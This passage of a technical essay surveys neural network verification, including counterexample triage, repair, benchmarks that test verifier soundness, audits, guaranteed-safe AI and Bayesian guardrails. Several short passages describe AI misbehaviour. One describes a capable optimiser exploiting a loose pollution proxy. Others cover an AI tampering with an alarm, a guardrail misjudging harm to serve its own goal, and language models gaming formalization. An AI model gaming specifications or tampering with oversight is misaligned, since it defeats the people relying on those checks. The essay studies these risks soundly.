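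Reproducing an alarm is usually easier for a neural network than for conventional software, because a verifier that reports a violation normally supplies the input that triggers it. Finding the cause is harder, because no line of code is at fault. In most networks, nearly every weight affects nearly every output, so cutting the network down to the relevant parts removes little. Sometimes the cause lies outside the weights. For example, Bak and Tran suspected that a jump in the input angle caused an ACAS Xu collision, and that jump is a fault in how engineers encoded the input.

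Analysts can also infer little about the number of faults from the number of counterexamples. Suppose the specification caps an output at 1 and the network gives 1.1 for some input. If the output changes by at most 5 for each unit of change in the input, every input less than 0.02 away also exceeds the cap, since 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. There are therefore infinitely many counterexamples around the first, and a verifier that runs again with only that point excluded can return another of them.

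Analysts can group counterexamples by the network's wrong answer, by where they fall in the input space, or by which ReLUs are active. The reasoning behind Z-ranking may also help. If a network passes 95 of 100 similar checks, the five failures are probably local faults. If it fails nearly all of them, the analyst should first suspect a common cause, such as a coarse verifier or an unsuitable radius. When Casadio and colleagues switched to a more precise verifier, it proved many more of the medical regions but hardly any more of the chatbot regions, so widespread failures can also be mostly real violations of the specification.

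### Repair by retraining

A programmer can often correct one line and leave the rest of the program alone. To repair a network, engineers usually adjust many weights at once, which can change its answers anywhere. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse the most common procedure:

1. Run a verifier. If it finds no counterexample, stop.
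2. Add the counterexample to a list.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network satisfies the specification on every input in the list, while performing its task as well as possible or changing as little as possible. Return to step 1.

A model with two adjustable numbers shows why the list is necessary. Let f(x) = wx + c, and require an output between 0 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model starts with w = 1.5 and c = 0, so f(1) = 1.5, which is too high. The smallest correction is w = 1.25 and c = −0.25, which gives f(1) = 1 but creates a new violation, because f(0) = −0.25 is too low. The next repair must satisfy the specification at both inputs. It sets w = 1 and c = 0, which meets the specification for every x from 0 to 1.

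Boetius and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes for linear models like this one and for a single ReLU. For whole networks, they found a case where it never finishes, but the specification in that case covers an unlimited range of inputs. Nobody knows whether it must finish when the range is limited, as it is for ordinary local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties. In theory, verifiers that return the worst violation are also the better choice, because the procedure can run forever if it receives arbitrary ones. In their experiments on ACAS Xu and a digit classifier, however, verifiers that stopped at the first violation did not cause this problem and made repair faster.

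The repair procedure treats the specification as correct. If the specification for the lamp requires "off" up to a brightness of 0.6, the verifier returns the harmless counterexample at 0.55, and the repair trains an accurate classifier to answer "off" there. The repaired classifier passes verification but is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6. Engineers should therefore decide whether a counterexample is harmless before they repair anything. After a repair, they also need to repeat the earlier checks and the ordinary accuracy tests, because the procedure preserves only the properties written into it.

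### An order for network triage

The cheapest steps should come first:

1. *Replay* the counterexample on the deployed system, with its own number format and order of operations. If the system breaks the specification, go to step 3.
2. *Refine* the analysis if the violation does not appear or the verifier gave no input. A more precise method, further splitting or more time may settle the question. If nothing does, the result stays "unknown". Calling it spurious would be a guess.
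3. *Judge* the behaviour against the requirement. For an image, this can mean asking several people what they see without showing them the original label.
4. *Change* the network if the violation is real, or the specification if the behaviour is harmless, and record the reason.

Replaying takes a single run, refining takes computer time, and judging takes people's time. Changing the network or the specification takes the most work, because it can invalidate earlier results. The order also matters because an engineer who skips refining may loosen a correct specification to get rid of an alarm that a better verifier would have removed.

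Two ACAS Xu properties show how step 3 distinguishes harmless violations from real faults. The violations of property 2 were harmless, so the property needed changing rather than the networks. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, so the network needed repair.

### Loosening a specification to silence alarms

Changing a specification is much easier than retraining a network, and either can make the alarm go away. For example, the car needs a gap of 2 m, the specification requires 4 m, and the unsafe network B sometimes stops only 1 m from the obstacle. The verifier first returns an approach that ends at 3.5 m. The engineer rightly judges it harmless and lowers the limit to 3.5 m. The next counterexample ends at 2.8 m, and the engineer lowers the limit again. By the third alarm, the engineer expects another harmless case and stops looking closely. If this continues, the limit eventually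 reaches 1 m, the closest network B ever stops to the obstacle, and it meets the specification.

Every early decision in this sequence was correct, but it was a mistake to take each new limit from the latest counterexample, because the specification gradually came to match whatever the network did. An engineer who had asked after the first alarm how much room the car needs would have set the limit at 2 m, and network B would have failed for a good reason.

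Some precautions make this less likely. The team can ask whoever changes a specification to justify the new version from the requirement, without mentioning the alarm. It can also keep every counterexample that people have judged real and test each new version against them. If the new specification permits any of them, it is too loose. A second reviewer, like the one who checks dismissals at Tencent, can look at what else the change allows.

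That last check matters more for networks than for conventional software. A Java developer can suppress a warning for a single method, but a network's counterexamples come in continuous regions. An engineer who wants to suppress one has to exempt the whole region, which may contain real violations as well as harmless ones. The activation patterns of Geng and colleagues exempted real violations by leaving misclassified images out of the specification, which turned known failures into proofs.

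Sometimes a violation is real but the team cannot repair it yet, as with the postponed fixes in the Java projects. The team can then record the violation as open and leave the specification unchanged. If the team loosens the specification instead, the next report will read "verified", and later readers will have no sign that a repair is still due.

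## How can the error in a verification report be estimated?

Suppose an engineer divides a system's inputs into 1,000 regions and runs a verifier on each. The report lists 700 regions as verified, 200 with counterexamples and 100 as unknown. The system misbehaves in 20% of the regions only if the verifier makes no mistakes, the specification matches the requirement, and none of the unknown regions contains a violation.

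Engineers can estimate these errors by running the verifier on problems with known answers, changing the system or the specification on purpose, measuring how much of a region breaks the specification, and having people check a sample of the verdicts.

### Problems with known answers

The judges of a benchmark rarely know the true answers, so they in effect count a problem as safe if no tool finds a counterexample.

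Counting a "verified" answer as correct unless some tool finds a counterexample favours faulty tools. Suppose 10 of 100 problems contain a violation that no tool finds. A correct verifier that proves 80 of the safe problems and answers "unknown" on the rest earns 800 points under VNN-COMP's rules. A faulty verifier that always answers "verified" earns 1,000. If the judges knew the true answers, the faulty verifier would earn 900 points for the safe problems and lose 1,500 for the others, scoring −600 overall. The bias is greatest on hard problems, because on easy ones some other tool usually finds the violation.

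*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2023. The verifier Marabou reported every problem in the benchmark as verified, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound.

To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 problems with a hidden violation. They mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every answer was "violated". The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of the 206, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly verified 10 in their worse configuration. PyRAT and a newer Marabou made no such errors, though neither could handle the transformers among the networks.

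α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both used a software library that mishandled one type of layer. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built problems that are hard to prove but safe by design. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine methods of construction, including these:

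- *Paired units.* Two ReLUs receive the same number s plus different constants, for example ReLU(s + 0.5) and ReLU(s). The first is never smaller than the second, so their difference is never negative. The network adds such differences to a positive constant to get the correct class's score and gives every other class 0, so the correct class always wins. For s between −1 and 1, a verifier that treats the units separately bounds the difference only between −1 and 1.5.
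- *A collapsed region.* The first layers compute t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β), which equals t for every x between α and β. Every input in the region therefore becomes the same point, and the answer cannot vary however large the rest of the network is.
- *Shrinking layers.* Each layer reduces the difference between any two inputs. Ten layers that each reduce it to 70% leave less than 3% of the original difference, too little to change the answer.
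- *An exact radius.* A solver computes the distance to the nearest input that changes the network's label. The problem then uses a slightly smaller radius.

They ran five verifiers on 225 of these problems, with ten minutes for each. The correct answer was always "verified".

| Verifier | Verified | False claim of a violation | Out of time or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
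| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false claims to numerical tolerances. For example, several tools reported a violation at a radius of 0.999 times the exact distance.

These 225 problems are all safe, so they cannot reveal a false "verified". To test for one, the researchers set the radius slightly above the exact distance, so that each problem contained a violation. This exposed a bug in one unnamed verifier. One step checked separately whether each wrong class could win, but kept only the last result. If an earlier one could win and the last could not, the verifier could still report "verified". The developers have since fixed the bug.

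α,β-CROWN left 14% of these safe problems undecided, which confirms that "unknown" often conceals a safe region. But this percentage doesn't carry over to other networks. On one type of problem, PyRAT proved all 14 cases and Marabou proved two.

The labels for the 22 problems based on polynomials are also less certain than the rest. Troxell and colleagues searched each problem for a violation from 50 random starting points and kept it if they found none. Those labels therefore depend on a failed search, which is the weakness they criticise in other benchmarks.

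Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in future contests. In the longer term, they want verifiers to supply each "verified" verdict with a proof that a separate program could check, but neither step would test the specification.

### Deliberate changes to the system or specification

Engineers can test a specification by making the system worse on purpose and running the verifier again. If the verdict is still "verified", the specification does not constrain what they changed.

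Network A from the braking example always leaves a gap of at least 3.0 m, and it needs to leave 2 m. Suppose an engineer alters it to stop 1.5 m closer every time, so its smallest gap becomes 1.5 m. If the verifier's bound also drops by 1.5 m, from 2.4 m to 0.9 m, the altered network still passes a specification that requires 0.5 m. This proves that the specification is loose, because it accepts an unsafe network. The altered network would fail a 2 m specification.

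The same test can show that a specification is too strict. If the engineer moves the stopping point by only 0.7 m, the smallest gap is 2.3 m, which is acceptable. A specification that requires 2.4 m passes the original network but rejects the altered one.

This technique is called *mutation*, and each altered system is a *mutant*. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) credits Hoskote and colleagues with bringing it to model checking. They call a part of a system *covered* if changing it makes the specification false. A vacuous specification may cover nothing, because no change to the system makes it fail.

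Changing one part at a time misses parts that back each other up. Suppose a specification requires at least one of two brakes to work. If an engineer disables only one brake, the system still meets the specification, so neither brake counts as covered, although the system needs one of them. The verdict changes only when the engineer disables both.

A specification can also remain true when a mutation delays the event it requires. Suppose a warning light must eventually come on, and a mutation delays it from the first second to the fifth. The specification still holds, but *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* explains that Hoskote and colleagues' definition counts the changed part as covered, because the light no longer comes on at the original moment.

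Mutation is also useful when language models write the specifications. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model writes eligibility rules in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and another model writes a program that should follow them. The researchers alter the eligibility conditions and flag any specification that does not distinguish the altered versions. They also look for programs that simply call the first model's rule, because these pass verification without showing that the second model worked out the same rule independently.

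Engineers can also change the specification and keep the system the same. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) checked a photograph classifier on 50 problems at a radius of 2/255, with three output conditions.

| What the classifier may confuse | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
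| Nothing | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Classes in the same narrow group, such as mammals | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| Classes in the same broad group, animals or vehicles | 45 | 1 | 4 |

The number of counterexamples fell from 11 to one under the loosest condition, which allows confusions within a broad group. The verifier proved at least six of the 11 problems under that condition, so their counterexamples were such confusions. Up to four others may have run out of time, which leaves open whether theirs were too. If the requirement also tolerates these confusions, at least six of the 11 counterexamples were harmless.

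The looser conditions also need checking. The researchers' grouping counts a horse as both an animal and a vehicle, so it allows the classifier to mistake a truck for a horse.

### The share of a region that breaks the specification

A single counterexample does not show how much of a region breaks the specification. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the *violation rate* as the fraction of a region's inputs that break the specification. It places the inputs on a fine grid so that they can be counted.

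The exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in a region breaks the specification and whether any input satisfies it. If both are true, the method splits the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. It stops when every piece is entirely good or entirely bad, then adds up the bad pieces. In the paper's example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points break the specification, a violation rate of 87.7%.

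Exact counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification and usually much slower. On networks with five inputs, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. CountingProVe instead estimates the count by random halving. It samples some violations, splits the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. If 50 violations remain after three splits, the estimate for the whole region is 50 × 2³ = 400. The program repeats this process 350 times, slightly reduces each estimate, and keeps the smallest, which is a valid lower limit with at least 99% probability. Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the specification gives an upper limit.

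For five ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, the ranges for the violation rate lie between 0.45% and 5.22%. For one of them, the range is 2.35% to 5.22%. Each calculation took about four hours. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such counts to choose the safest network, but these five ranges all overlap, so they don't show which network violates the property least often.

A violation rate also gives every input equal weight. If a system spends half its time in the 3% of a region where it fails, it fails half the time. The rate includes harmless violations too, like those of property 2.

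Another approach bounds the set of inputs that satisfy the specification, called the *preimage* of the acceptable outputs, from inside and outside. An inner set (an under-approximation) gives a lower limit on the share of an input region that satisfies the specification, and an outer set (an over-approximation) gives an upper limit. If the inner set fills 94% of the region and the outer set fills 97%, between 3% and 6% of the region violates the specification.

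*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both the inner and outer sets by splitting the region and approximating the network on each piece. One of the paper's networks assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. Computing the exact preimages took an average of 53 minutes. PREMAP took about one second to find an inner set with 94.5% of the exact area, and another second to find an outer set whose area was 8.1% too large.

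An inner set can also prove a weaker specification, such as "at least 90% of the region gets the right answer". In an example from *When to Trust AI* (2023), the inner set fills 94.3% of the region, so the weaker specification holds. At most 5.7% of the region can violate the original specification.

Random sampling is cheaper but gives only a statistical guarantee. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, calculate how many random inputs must all satisfy the specification before one can conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that at least a share R of the region does:

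n = ln δ / ln R

For 95% confidence that at least 97% of a region satisfies the specification, δ is 0.05 and R is 0.97, so n is 99. The same formula applies to verdicts that people check by hand.

### An audit of the verdicts

In an audit, people judge a random sample of verdicts against the requirement, much as they judge counterexamples during triage. They look at the input and the system's answer for each sampled counterexample, and at several inputs and answers for each sampled verified region. The report discussed earlier has 700 verified regions, 200 counterexamples and 100 unknowns.

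The auditors examine 50 of the 200 counterexamples and find 30 harmless, so the other 20 (40%) are real violations. If the sample is typical, about 80 of the 200 are real.

They also examine 100 of the 700 verified regions and find no violation, which does not prove that there are none. If a share q of the verified regions contained a violation, a sample of 100 would miss them all with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when q is about 3%, so the 95% upper limit on the number of verified regions with a violation is about 21 (3% of 700).

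Nobody has checked the unknown regions, so anywhere from none to all 100 may contain a violation. The total is between 80 and 80 + 21 + 100 = 201 regions, or 8% to 20.1%. The reported 20% is almost at the top of this range by coincidence, because the report counts about 120 harmless counterexamples as violations and leaves out the unknown regions.

The estimate of 80 has its own sampling error. A standard 95% range for the share of real counterexamples is

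0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.4 ± 0.14

This gives 53 to 107 real violations among the 200.

| Verdict | Regions | Audit result | Regions with a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 200 | 20 of 50 real | 53 to 107 |
| Verified | 700 | 0 of 100 | 0 to 21 |
| Unknown | 100 | Not checked | 0 to 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 53 to 228 |

The full range is 5.3% to 22.8%. The confidence in the total is at least about 90%, not 95%, because any of the separate limits could be wrong.

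More than half of the range's width comes from the 100 unknown regions, so the engineer would gain most by resolving those. If a stronger verifier proved 70 of them, and an audit found those proofs as reliable as the earlier ones, the upper end would fall from 228 to about 160.

The calculation also assumes that a region with a harmless counterexample contains no real violation. This may be false, because a verifier usually stops at the first counterexample. Without that assumption, all 200 regions might contain a real violation, and the upper end would rise to 321, or 32%. The engineer can check the assumption by correcting the specification to permit the harmless behaviour and verifying those regions again. The audit also does not cover inputs outside the 1,000 regions, such as rewordings that nobody generated.

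Above all, the audit assumes that auditors recognise violations and look at the right inputs. An auditor who reviews ACAS Xu advisories one at a time could approve every one and miss a collision that develops over two minutes. The two people who checked rewritten chatbot questions for Casadio and colleagues often disagreed about which ones had changed meaning. If auditors notice only half of the violations in the verified regions, the upper limit for those regions doubles to about 6%, or 41 regions.

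An engineer can test the auditors by secretly adding regions with known violations to their sample. If they find 18 of 20, they notice about 90% of violations, and correcting for the ones they miss raises the limit from 21 to 23 regions. This correction is too small if the planted violations are easier to spot than the ones the system produces.

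## Do conservative specifications work for general-purpose AI?

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers and chooses among five advisories, yet its ten written properties did not rule out collisions. A general-purpose AI system may write software, advise patients and place orders, so nobody can list its possible inputs or say in advance which outputs would do damage. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such systems should nevertheless come with quantitative safety guarantees. They call their family of designs *guaranteed safe AI*. Each design has three parts:

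- A *world model* describes what could happen in the world after each action.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and proposes to open a valve. The world model predicts a pressure between 3 and 6 bar, and the specification requires less than 8 bar, so the verifier approves the command. The predicted range is meant to be an over-approximation, which means it includes every pressure that could occur and possibly some that could not. If the range were wider, from 3 to 9 bar, the verifier would refuse the command, and the refusal might be a false alarm.

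In this arrangement, the verifier can check each command before it takes effect, without analysing the network that proposed it. This partly answers an objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully handle. Checking the commands avoids that problem, but the guarantee then depends on the world model (B ⊆ B′ in the earlier chain) and the specification (S ⊆ R).

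### Defining harm

"Never harm anyone" is an obvious candidate for a specification, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a formal definition that uses a causal model, a value between 0 and 1 for every outcome, and a default value that represents what would normally happen. An action causes harm if its outcome is worth less than the default and some other action would have led to a better one.

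Suppose a chatbot advises someone to take a job, and the outcome is worth 0.6, while different advice would have led to an outcome worth 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the advice was harmful, but if the default is 0.5, it wasn't. Raising the default therefore makes the specification stricter. The definition leaves the default to whoever writes the specification, and it also leaves open how to value and predict outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point".

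An otherwise logical specification could also use a neural network to recognise human concepts such as "injured". But the network can misclassify, and a proof would then certify its errors, as happened with image classifiers.

### How can anyone tell that a specification is strict?

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding the exact boundary by using conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One of their examples requires that the AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such a condition would rule out a great deal of useful work, but it might still permit something harmful.

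Screening DNA orders illustrates the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't understand what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that proving a sequence safe in this sense would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters reply that a cruder rule may be enough, such as refusing any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. This rule would allow sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as making bacteria produce a toxin, even though it is strict enough to block some gene therapies. Unless another rule covers those harmful sequences, the specification is mismatched.

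A strict specification is easier to justify when it blocks something concrete that the harm depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time. If a chip shuts down after 30 days, an AI running on it can't take a harmful action on day 31, however harm is defined, but the shutdown rule doesn't prevent harmful actions during the first 30 days.

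AI systems could help by producing cases where two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can judge which is right. This finds errors in a specification, but it can't show that none remain, and it won't find an error that both candidates share.

### Can the world model be accurate enough?

Critics of the approach object that proving something about a model of the world does not prove it about the world itself. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal tools to check the design of an onboard computer system, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

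Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this gives 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps n small. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, which is hard for situations nobody has seen.

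They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because finding one plan that works requires less understanding of the world than a safety proof, which has to cover everything that might go wrong.

Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, so they propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person instead. The system must meet the specification whichever of them occurs. The difficulty is deciding how wide to make the set.

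A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 m to stop. If the world model allows a pedestrian to step out at any distance ahead, the verifier can approve only a stationary car. If the model excludes pedestrians stepping out less than 10 m ahead, the verifier can approve this speed, but the proof doesn't cover a child who runs out 5 m ahead.

Choosing which human reactions to include in the model is much harder for a chatbot. Almost any reply could lead some conceivable reader to do something harmful, so if the model includes every possible reaction, almost no reply counts as safe. An engineer who wants the chatbot to answer questions has to exclude some reactions, with nothing like a stopping distance to guide which ones.

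### Narrow tasks and whole systems

The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends the approach for narrower tasks, using a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If a car follows these rules and its sensors are correct, any accident is due to someone else's behaviour. A neural network can still do the driving, while a simpler, verified program blocks any command that breaks the rules.

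This makes the problem manageable partly by changing the requirement from avoiding every collision to avoiding only those the car would cause. The change is reasonable because people ask roughly the same of human drivers, but a passenger can still be hurt when another driver ignores the rules.

Specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part also helps. Recognising pedestrians in pictures is hard to specify, but "the car stays at least 2 m from every pedestrian" is easy to write down because it is a condition on positions. The guarantee then depends on how often the car fails to detect people. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give this kind of calculation as an example of a stronger safety argument. The calculation fails if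 one cause, such as heavy snow, affects both sensors.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests accepting far more false refusals than false approvals for requests that might help someone build a biological weapon. The rarer dangerous requests are, the more harmless requests a filter refuses for each dangerous one it receives. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, that ratio is about 1,000 to one. A laboratory supplier might accept this because staff can review the refused orders, but a general assistant that wrongly refused 1% of requests would annoy a lot of people.

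Much of the disagreement is about how much valuable work has boundaries that someone can write down. Advocates of conservative specifications point to power grids and supply chains as examples, and some concede that open-ended chatbots are a poor fit.

### Goodhart's law

When people can't specify what they want, they often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually correlates with it. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations and still fail when a capable system optimises against it.

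Suppose a specification for a factory limits pollution as measured by one sensor, and 10,000 production plans satisfy it. The cheapest plan saves money by dumping waste where the sensor can't detect it. A system that picks a permitted plan at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing this harmful plan. If the system instead takes the cheapest of ten random plans, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and if it takes the cheapest of all 10,000, it will choose the harmful plan every time.

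The specification is equally loose in all three cases, but the gap becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at searching. Random checks are unlikely to reveal this, since an auditor who examines 99 of the plans has only about a 1% chance of seeing the harmful one.

If the specification were strict in every case, no harmful plan would satisfy it, and a stronger search would do no damage. Overly strict conditions only rule out useful plans, whereas a single loose condition may be enough for a capable system to exploit. That is a good reason to err on the strict side, but it also means that a specification that is strict in nearly every case isn't good enough.

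### Limiting the probability of harm

A system can consider many world models and interpretations of harm instead of committing to one of each. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assign a probability to each of a set of theories about the world and update these probabilities as data arrive. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. A program called a *guardrail* blocks the action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much risk.

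To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Call the theories it keeps T(α), the true theory τ*, the data so far D and the proposed action together with its circumstances x. Then

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ, D) among the theories τ in T(α)

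This holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the system's prior probability for the true theory.

Four theories are enough to show how the rule works:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 90% |

If α is 0.2, the guardrail keeps theories 1 and 2 and puts the risk at no more than 5%. If α is 0.05, it also keeps theory 3, and the limit rises to 20%. If α is 0.01, it keeps all four, and the limit is 90%. The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 5.5%. An engineer who accepts a risk of up to 10% would allow the action in the first case and refuse it in the other two.

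For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence when each theory starts with a probability of 25%, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The guardrail then keeps theory 4 and blocks the action.

The result assumes that the true theory is in the set and started with a probability above zero. It also assumes that the system can calculate the probabilities, which usually takes too much computation to do exactly. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound as well, using the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. That bound holds only after enough data, and only if the observations are independent draws from the same source.

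If the set includes several interpretations of "harm", the guardrail can be cautious about those as well. One theory might be that an alarm records harm correctly, and another that the data show only what the alarm recorded. As long as the alarm works, the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the alarm if the first theory counts tampering as harmful. This gives some protection against Goodhart's law, but only if somebody included the right interpretation.

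### What caution cost in the experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simple game. At each of up to 25 steps, an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If the reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes" and ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The agent starts by treating 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible reward patterns as equally likely.

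They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes with both less reward and more explosions.

The formal guarantee applies when α is small, which makes the guardrail more cautious. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Larger values gave the agent more freedom, but when α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

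Even a guardrail with access to the true pattern was unsafe if it allowed too much risk per step. With a 10% chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't ensure that a long series of actions is safe. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

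### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail is itself a learned system, so it might misjudge harm in a way that serves some goal of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "disinterested" predictor, which is trained only to explain a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its predictions.

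Their guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures risk in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the log-odds by at least a set threshold. This scale is sensitive to changes in small risks. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first answer and allow the second, although the second adds ten times as much probability of harm.

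The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that adds more than an accepted amount of risk even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

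These numbers are only illustrative, and neither comes from the theorem. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Tests could show that R is too large, but Bengio and colleagues say that tests alone can't confirm that it is small.

The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It needs a separate assumption about long deployments, because many small risks can add up. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds, a 0.1% risk would grow to about 13%. The framework also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false for someone asking whether chest pain is an emergency.

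The designers must still define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think their argument needs a perfect definition, but the guardrail can only protect against the event the designers define.

### Written policies as logic

Companies already have written rules for many of the tasks they give to AI systems, so a verifier could check answers against those rules instead of a general idea of harm. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), a language model translates the rules and the chatbot's answer into logical formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether they are consistent.

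Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, except for sale items, and a chatbot tells a customer that a sale item bought ten days ago can be returned. If the translation of this policy includes the exception, the solver finds a contradiction and rejects the answer. If the translation leaves it out, the specification is loose and the solver approves the answer, even though the solver itself has made no mistake.

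Translation errors are common. *FOL-Proof* (2026) examined 3,000 translations by language models on a set of reasoning problems. Of these, 1,288 were too malformed for a program to read, and only 692 (23%) were correct according to the reference. A checker that rejected everything would have been right 77% of the time. The paper's own checker did far better, but all its remaining disagreements with the reference were false acceptances, ten on this set and 42 on another. The ten followed two patterns, so a similar mistake in a real policy could affect every answer that depends on the same kind of rule.

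*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found large gains from logic on objective policies but limited gains on subjective ones, because the language model made errors when it extracted the facts. A solver can compare 10 days with 30, but it relies on the model to decide whether a message was "intended to cause harm".

Adding more proof doesn't remove this weakness. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a policy into a formal specification, then writes a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy. *RAISE* (2026), which covers access-control rules, makes the same division explicit. A solver proves that each access policy passes a set of generated checks, while a language model and people review only a sample to see whether the checks match the written requirement. A translation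 can also assume what it is supposed to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classes this as clear gaming, but a solver will accept the result because the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

Error rates are also available for checks on AI agents that handle customer requests, where the check need not use logic. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared a verifier's decisions with the known correct outcomes:

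| Task | Wrong outcomes rejected | Correct outcomes rejected |
|---|---|---|
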